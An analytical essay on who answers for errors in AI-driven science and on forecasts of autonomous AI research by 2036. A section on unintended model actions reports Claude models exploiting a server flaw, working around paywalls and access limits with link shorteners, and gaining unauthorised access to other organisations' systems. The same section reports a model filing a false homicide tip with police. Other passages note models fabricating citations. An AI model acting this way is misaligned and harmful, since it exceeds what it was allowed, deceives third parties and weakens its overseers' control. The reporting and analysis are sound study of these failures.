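Suppose an agent tests whether a compound blocks an enzyme. The enzyme makes a glowing product, so blocking it reduces the light. The true brightness is 150,000 units without the compound and 75,000 with it, so the compound halves the enzyme's activity. But the detector can't record anything above 60,000, so it reads 60,000 both times, and the agent concludes that the compound has no effect. The scientists publish this conclusion. Another laboratory then spends six months developing the compound because it supposedly doesn't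 affect the enzyme.

A sensible map might assign the duties like this:

| Duty | Assistant | Collaborator | Autonomous collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise the experiment | Scientist | Principal investigator, after reviewing the joint plan | Institution, in advance, for each class of experiment |
| Monitor it | Scientist | Scientist, with automatic checks | Named operator, with alarms the agent can't change |
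| Stop it | Scientist | Scientist or operator | Operator or safety officer |
| Verify the conclusion | Scientist, from the raw readings | A colleague who didn't help develop the idea | Independent team, using a different instrument |
| Investigate the failure | Principal investigator | Principal investigator and integrator | Institution, with the integrator and developer |
| Report the error to the journal and the other laboratory | Principal investigator | Principal investigator | Institution |
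| Answer for the paper | Human authors | Human authors | Named human guarantor, backed by the institution |

At the assistant stage, most of the fault lies with the scientist. Two readings exactly at the detector's limit are an obvious warning to anyone who knows the instrument, and the scientist could have looked at them.

A scientist who has spent weeks developing an idea with a collaborator may want the result to be true, so the map assigns the checking to a colleague. If the colleague never sees the raw readings, the principal investigator is at fault for arranging a check that couldn't work.

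With an autonomous collaborator, the institution is mainly at fault if nobody looked at the readings because it had decided that nobody needed to. If the map required a second instrument and the independent team skipped that test, the team is at fault instead.

Some duties are the same at every stage. If the detector's software marked both readings "out of range" and the integrator's program deleted the warning, the integrator shares the fault in all three cases. The other laboratory would have been wise to repeat one measurement before spending six months on the compound, but its failure to do so doesn't excuse the first laboratory.

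To investigate any of this, people need records that the agent can't alter. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) argues that when AI runs a whole project, people have to trace responsibility through individual claims, and that naming the system or the stage where people used it isn't enough. In this case, the record would connect the words "no effect" to the two readings and to the person who checked them.

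The map matters most for hazardous experiments, because an injury, unlike an error in a published paper, can't be undone. King suggests that a laboratory might let a system choose routine experiments but require human approval for hazardous or irreversible ones. The person who approves them should be able to stop the equipment as well as the software.

### Mistakes that AI makes more likely

A faulty detector can mislead anybody, but some errors are much more typical of AI. Feng and colleagues describe a model without internet access that supported a claim about knots by citing a theorem in a 2013 journal article. The model gave authors, a title, a volume and page numbers, but the article does not exist.

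Internet access alone didn't solve the problem. Extensive training in using search tools made obvious fabrications much rarer, but left subtler errors. In one answer, the model attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a real 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. An editor can catch an invented reference by searching for its title, but has to read the paper to discover that it doesn't contain the cited result. Authors are responsible for both kinds of error, because they can check their references before they publish.

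Authors have a harder time noticing when a model has reused someone's argument without credit, as Steven Miller says happened in OpenAI's paper on packing balls. They can search the literature, but usually only the developer can search the training data. By King's reasoning, the developer should share the duty, perhaps by offering authors a tool that looks for close matches.

Sometimes the name on a paper is false. *AICID* (2026) describes a case Spinellis documented in 2025, in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without their knowledge. The paper proposes identifiers for AI authors, linked to the person who deployed the system. These identifiers would help readers trace honest work, but a fraudster could leave them out.

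King's main concern is the "industrialisation of error", in which one faulty model, dataset or workflow repeats a hidden mistake in thousands of results. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each write their own analysis program, and each program has a 5% chance of a serious bug. About 50 laboratories will get wrong results, and their disagreement with the other 950 will help to expose the errors. If all 1,000 use the same program, there is a 5% chance that every result is wrong. The average number of wrong results is still 50, but the laboratories all agree, and repeating the analysis with the same program would seem to confirm the mistake.

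The developer can fix such a bug for every user at once, but the fix doesn't correct papers already published. Journals would have to find those papers, which they can do only if each paper lists the exact version of the system it used.

### When is human review real?

King warns that having a person sign off on whatever an automated system produces may give only an "illusion of accountability". To review the work properly, the person needs enough information, time, authority and competence. In the enzyme example, the reviewer would need the raw readings, time to study them, knowledge of the detector's limit, and the authority to stop the paper.

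Time to review AI-written papers is already short. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) reports that the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), which writes papers with little human involvement, produced more than 166 papers in 417 hours in early 2026, or about one every two and a half hours. Reviewing them all at four hours each would take one person about 17 working weeks.

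Pal and Mueller built software to help people decide which papers to read first, and tested it on an initial 103. Its automated reviewer gave about three quarters of the papers a score between 5 and 6, so the scores alone give little guidance. The low-scoring papers more often had poor comparisons with existing methods, missing references and too little statistical testing. Sorting papers this way is better than reading them in random order, but Pal and Mueller acknowledge that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they review.

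Journals and conferences face the same pressure, as Kretschmer's pile of 42 papers suggests. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that AI systems will produce findings far faster than reviewers can check them, which could let more false results into the literature. This is plausible, but the number of papers doesn't measure how carefully people read each one.

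A reviewer with plenty of time may also stop paying attention. King notes that people become less vigilant after a system has been right many times. For example, a reviewer might see 199 good reports from an agent for every one with a serious mistake. Reviewers may become less competent too, since a researcher who has never analysed raw data by hand may not recognise a misleading analysis.

Requiring approval for everything would make this worse. King would base the amount of oversight on how well the system has performed, how uncertain the result is, and how serious and reversible a mistake would be. An institution could also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a report with a known error, such as one in which both readings equal the detector's limit. If they approve it, their signatures give little assurance that other reports are sound.

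### A false tip to the police

People can also take a long time to notice what an agent has done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that its Claude models, working on real websites, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted sensitive forms. They also worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on their own web tool. An agent gathering scientific data could easily run into similar restrictions.

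In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the killer. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

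| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submitted the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic found it in its logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* | 81 |
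| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | 83 |

The police, who had not known about the tip, called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. So a spam filter, rather than anyone supervising the test, prevented the harm.

Part of the delay came from the order in which Anthropic searched. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and looked for less serious cases only later. It was reasonable to look for the worst cases first, but doing so delayed telling the police.

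Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts, including one that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found that case only after noticing the omission in August.

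Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those at one minute each, so AI has to do most of the checking at this scale. The review found the four known cases again and no others as severe, which is encouraging, but it can't rule out a kind of misbehaviour that Claude doesn't recognise.

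Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal effects. Rijo points out that the company investigated itself and didn't say how many incidents it found or how often they occurred. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring works.

There is no responsibility gap here, even though nobody could have predicted the exact wording of the false tip. Anthropic set the task and controlled the test. It could have foreseen that a model visiting random web pages would find forms, and it could have blocked them. A research institution that took 72 days to find a mistake in its logs would be in a similar position, and by then other laboratories might be relying on a false result.

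### Should developers pay?

Several American politicians want to make AI developers answer for more of the harm their models cause. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. In September, senators were discussing a draft bill with a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws.

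Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

A duty of care could lead to a different result from liability for unintended actions. A developer that had taken every reasonable step would satisfy a duty of care, even if its model still caused harm. Under the SAFE AI Act, it might have to pay anyway, depending on the final wording. At least for compensation, this would deal with the hardest case in Matthias's argument, where everyone was careful and the machine did something unforeseeable.

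Neither approach would obviously help the laboratory that lost six months on the compound. Misreading a detector isn't clearly an action against another laboratory, and people decided to publish the result. Such laws would probably matter more for agents that contact strangers, enter other organisations' computers or control equipment.

The best argument for making developers pay is that they can fix a fault for all their users at once. But a developer may not know that an integrator deleted a warning. And if developers had to pay for every mistake, laboratories would have less reason to check their results. Courts could instead divide the cost according to who knew about the risk and who could have prevented the harm, provided the people involved had kept good enough records.

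## Will autonomous scientific collaborators arrive by 2036?

Forecasts of automated science cover at least three kinds of work. Some concern AI that does AI research, where experiments run on computers and a score often shows whether they worked. Others concern mathematics, where a proof assistant can check the answer. The most ambitious concern any science, including those that require physical experiments, such as growing cells or heating powders. A forecast about AI research could therefore come true in 2027 while chemistry laboratories stay much as they are.

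### What the forecasters are predicting

OpenAI has two dated targets, both for AI research. Sam Altman said in an October 2025 livestream that it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026).

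The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the Superhuman AI Researcher as its main milestone. A company has one once it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In the group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

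Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was more cautious in February. His model predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reports that another forecasting group, Sentinel, recently moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman expect AI to discover new mathematics "very soon" (*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, 2026). For science as a whole, King writes that progress toward the Nobel Turing Challenge's 2050 goal is "ahead of schedule".

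| Who, and when | What should arrive | Kind of science | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Intern-level research assistant | AI research | September 2026 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated researcher | AI research | March 2028 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% automation | AI research | About 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research | Probably 2027 |
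| Barkeshli and colleagues, 2026 | AI that discovers new mathematics | Mathematics | "Very soon" |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Any, at least the desk work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | Not limited to one | About 2028 |
| King, 2026 | Nobel-quality discoveries | Any, with experiments | Before 2050 |

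None of these milestones quite describes an autonomous collaborator. A Superhuman AI Researcher might choose excellent questions but never explain its answers to anyone, so it would be autonomous but not a collaborator.

### The target OpenAI has met

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, "according to our measurements", the company had reached its first target, a research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

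This claim is believable, since agents in outside tests have run hundreds of experiments with little help. But OpenAI assessed its own system, and outsiders can't apply "intern-level" as a standard. The intern is also only an assistant, since OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. The 2028 target is therefore a much better test, although OpenAI intends that researcher to work under human supervision too.

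### How much of AI research does AI already do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

If the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in early 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds (the share divided by the remainder) grow by a constant factor. Claude's odds grew 35-fold, from about 0.01 to 0.35. If that continues, Claude will lead 99% of the work by about June 2027. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's graph of how automated different research tasks are, and expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027.

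Both calculations assume that the remaining work resembles the work Claude already leads, but a company would probably hand over the easiest work first and decisions about what to investigate last. The 26% is also a rough figure, because Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

METR provides a more independent estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what they found:

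| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with the previous year and a half | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a guess |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. A model's capability depends on how much computing its developers use to train it and how efficient their methods are. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth in capability. To double that growth without computing growing faster, better methods must supply three times as much as before, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2.

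Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing. Under this model, tripling the rate with the same computing takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises the estimate to around ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

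That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the model. In July, Kwa argued only that the speed-up was more than twofold, based on how much more code Anthropic's staff were producing.

The acceleration may have a different explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 and still in use, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast that year. The company had just introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed the change to AI doing the research, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later.

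This fits the public scores well, and METR says that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But METR's 80% guess concerns what sustains the faster pace now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is better.

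### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's data raise a similar problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any further training.

In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and is now rising by 17% a year.

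The new trend covers less than a year, and a jump at one company can have ordinary causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code was small.

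The loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad measures of capability don't show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss.

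OpenAI's models are evidently getting better at prediction much faster than before. But the figures don't separate improvements found by people from those found by AI, so they are only weak evidence that AI will soon do research on its own.

### How the forecasters get to 2027

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's report into a date. They estimate that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, and combine several methods:

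| Method | When it predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that comes with each gain in capability | July or December 2027 |
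| Run the group's full model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods agree quite well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. The last method also keeps only the simulations that matched the November result, which assumes that the model is otherwise sound. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. A surprise that big could also mean that the model is wrong about how AI research works, or that the 1.7 figure is too high.

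A date of 2027 is therefore possible, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it. Even if a Superhuman AI Researcher took eight years longer than the group expects, it would arrive in 2035, still before the end of the window in 2036.

### Will the other sciences follow?

AI that improves itself should also become better at chemistry and biology, but recent progress has been uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The paper found no sign of acceleration on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools.

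King has general reasons for optimism about science. Scientific problems are narrow enough that a system can work on them without knowing much about unrelated subjects such as politics. Nature also doesn't try to deceive anyone, unlike an opponent in business or war. A broken instrument can still mislead a system, as the Duhem–Quine problem shows, but it won't adapt to avoid detection.

King's claim that progress is ahead of schedule is easier to accept for mathematics than for the laboratory sciences. OpenAI's unit distance result came 24 years before the 2050 deadline, and no self-driving laboratory has done anything comparable. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues list several AI-generated hypotheses that laboratories have confirmed, including designs for small antibody-like proteins that bind to variants of the COVID-19 virus. In every case, people chose the problem and ran the experiments.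 The time that physical experiments take also limits how much a project can gain from faster reasoning.

### Can success at answering become success at asking?

AI systems have nearly always worked on questions that people gave them. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) argues that recognising which questions matter will remain a human task, because it depends on taste, experience and a field's shared culture.

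Barkeshli and colleagues illustrate why taste is necessary. Joining every pair of ten true statements with "and" gives about 100 new true statements. Joining those in pairs gives about 10,000, and after five rounds there are around 10³². A machine could prove such statements forever without finding one that anybody wants to read.

The best reply is that taste may improve with training, as other skills do. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article says Claude "matched" the human's judgement 51% of the time, so it isn't clear whether Claude's choices were better or just similar.

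The next step in a project is easier to judge than a new research topic, because the project already has a goal. But the improvement took only five months, and a ten-year forecast can hold even if such judgement isn't good yet, as long as it keeps improving. Even if Moradifam is right that a field's members decide what counts as interesting, a machine could learn to predict their decisions, as a new doctoral student does.

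### Would machines agree too much?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have written. This could make the model good at repeating the consensus and bad at noticing when the consensus is wrong. For example, most doctors in 1980 blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found that a bacterium causes many ulcers. A model trained on the medical literature of 1980 would probably have given that idea a very low probability.

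The unit distance result is good evidence that later training can overcome this. Moradifam explains that OpenAI's model used ideas from algebraic number theory to find arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, for a fixed ε > 0. This contradicted Erdős's conjecture, and mathematicians could check that the result was correct.

That reply is weaker where nothing can quickly show that the consensus is wrong. If another language model ranks a biologist's hypotheses, both models may be biased toward the familiar one. The biologist could then spend years on experiments testing a popular but wrong idea.

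Conformity can also be a problem for a whole field, even if each suggestion is sensible. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want scientists to learn to resist the "homogenizing pull of automation". Suppose 200 research groups each have a 1% chance of trying an unfashionable idea. If they choose independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them tries it. If they all follow one recommendation from a model that has a 1% chance of recommending that idea, the chance that any group tries it falls to 1%.

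Asking the model 200 times would restore the 87%, but only if its answers were independent. Researchers could test this by checking how often different laboratories get the same suggestion. Conformity seems unlikely to prevent autonomous systems from arriving, but it could make their discoveries less important than one would expect from their number.

### Can experts keep up with the checking?

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues think the main limit on autonomous science is now verification. They also warn that fluent writing makes unsupported claims harder to spot. They cite a study of agents that organisations already use, which found that most agents took only a handful of steps before a person intervened and that reliability was the biggest obstacle.

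If a field's experts can check 1,000 results a month and AI produces 3,000, there will be a backlog of 24,000 unchecked results after a year. Clearing it would take the experts two years, even if AI produced no more.

Proof assistants such as Lean remove much of this burden in mathematics, although people still have to decide whether a theorem is new and worth knowing. Mathematicians have also come to accept some proofs they don't fully understand. Moradifam cites the four-colour theorem, whose proof relies on a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. Experimental scientists have no equivalent, so they would need robots to replicate results, and would still have to find out whether the robots share the same faults.

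A shortage of checkers would slow the growth of reliable knowledge more than it would delay the arrival of capable machines. It could still delay the evidence that those machines have arrived, because nobody can tell from an unchecked discovery whether a system does good science.

### Could laws or lawsuits stop it?

Several AI companies are now discussing whether to slow their own development. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced models. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models.

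The proposal has gaps. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss doesn't include the effects of reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could therefore still make its models more capable with reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that it could also use the waiting time to look for better training methods.

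Governments could impose limits instead. Transformer reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would let the United States government restrict how fast AI capabilities grow. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits have asked a California court to block further development of the most advanced models. The bill is not law, and the court has not decided the case.

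A short pause wouldn't change the answer for 2036 much. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a halt would have to last about nine years to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher past 2036. Systems for experimental science are further behind, so even a three-year delay could matter there. But much of the remaining work is on robots, instruments and records, which a limit on training large models wouldn't directly restrict.

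### Do scientists want autonomous collaborators?

Some scientists may simply decline. Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, says that it does not, and answers three arguments in favour:

| Argument for autonomous AI | Hosseini's answer |
|---|---|
| It will speed up discoveries that improve health | Science improves health only when it serves human values, which people dispute and can't easily turn into algorithms |
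| It will make research cheaper | Estimates leave out the costs of developing and supervising the systems, checking their output and redoing faulty work |
| It will help with urgent problems such as climate change | We already know enough to act, and the systems themselves harm the environment |

Hosseini would rather have AI check and strengthen research that people do. This would also ease the shortage of checkers.

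The argument about cost is persuasive, because few published figures include the time people spend checking. The argument about climate is weaker. We may know enough to start cutting emissions, but discovering better batteries or cheaper ways to make cement would still help. King replies more broadly that science has to become much more productive to meet such challenges, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this.

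The physicist Iulia Georgescu raises a different objection in *Science Needs Scientists*, that discovery is not the same as understanding. The paper draws on de Regt's view that whether a theory is intelligible depends on its users' skills. Scientists who don't take part in an inquiry may never acquire those skills.

One reader of the essay asks why another AI system couldn't make the theory intelligible by applying it. That would be enough for someone who wants a working drug, but not for someone who studies black holes to understand them, because a machine can't do the understanding for them.

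This is a good reason for scientists to keep doing some research themselves and to prefer systems that explain their ideas, but it gives a drug company little reason to wait. Funders and companies, as well as university scientists, would have to refuse autonomous systems to prevent their arrival, though a narrower refusal could affect which fields use them.

### How good were earlier forecasts?

In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who later worked on BACON, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996, 28 years after their deadline. A result as important as the unit distance one took until 2026, 58 years after the deadline.

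Recent forecasts have done better over shorter periods. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, which the group considered the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. That is a good result for such a detailed forecast, although the group graded itself.

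Since then, the same group has been surprised in the other direction. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, the group said its dates had moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Three months later, it expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

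Ferreira da Silva and colleagues had a similar experience with laboratories. Their field advanced more in a year than their first roadmap had anticipated, but no system made a new discovery and confirmed it experimentally by itself. Forecasters seem better at predicting that the parts of such a system will improve than when somebody will combine them.

### What to look for by 2028 and 2031

On this evidence, there is perhaps a 90% chance that an autonomous collaborator will exist in mathematics by 2036. AI research seems slightly less certain, at around 85%, because a deliberate slowdown would probably target it first. For a system that works across the experimental sciences, the chance is about even. A system limited to one well-automated field is more likely. These figures are judgements, and the following observations should change them:

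| Kind of science and date | Would raise the probability | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, by 2028 | An agent invents a training method as good as a recent human one it hasn't seen, and reports its results honestly | OpenAI misses its March target, or meets it only by its own definition |
| AI research, by 2031 | Outsiders confirm that research directions chosen by AI do better than those chosen by people | AI does nearly all the experiments, but people still choose the directions |
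| Mathematics, by 2028 | Mathematicians with no ties to the developer adopt a concept that an agent invented | Nearly every major AI result still answers a question posed by people |
| Mathematics, by 2031 | An agent builds on its own discoveries for a year, and specialists still find the new ones interesting | Its later results become trivial or repetitive |
| Experimental science, by 2028 | A system chooses a question, runs the experiments and makes a discovery that another laboratory replicates | People still choose the question or run the experiments in every important case |
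| Experimental science, by 2031 | The same system does this in two unrelated fields | Engineers have to rebuild the system for each new field |

The observations for mathematics draw on ten criteria that Barkeshli and colleagues propose for an agent that discovers mathematics. Among other things, the agent should invent definitions, select a few of its results as interesting, explain its choice, and keep making discoveries as it adds earlier ones to its knowledge.

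How far an observation should change the probability depends on how surprising it would be. Suppose there is a 60% chance of seeing the 2028 experimental result if autonomous collaborators will arrive across the experimental sciences by 2036, and a 15% chance if they won't. If we start from even odds, seeing the result would raise the probability of arrival to 80% (0.6/(0.6 + 0.15)), and not seeing it would lower the probability to 32% (0.4/(0.4 + 0.85)).
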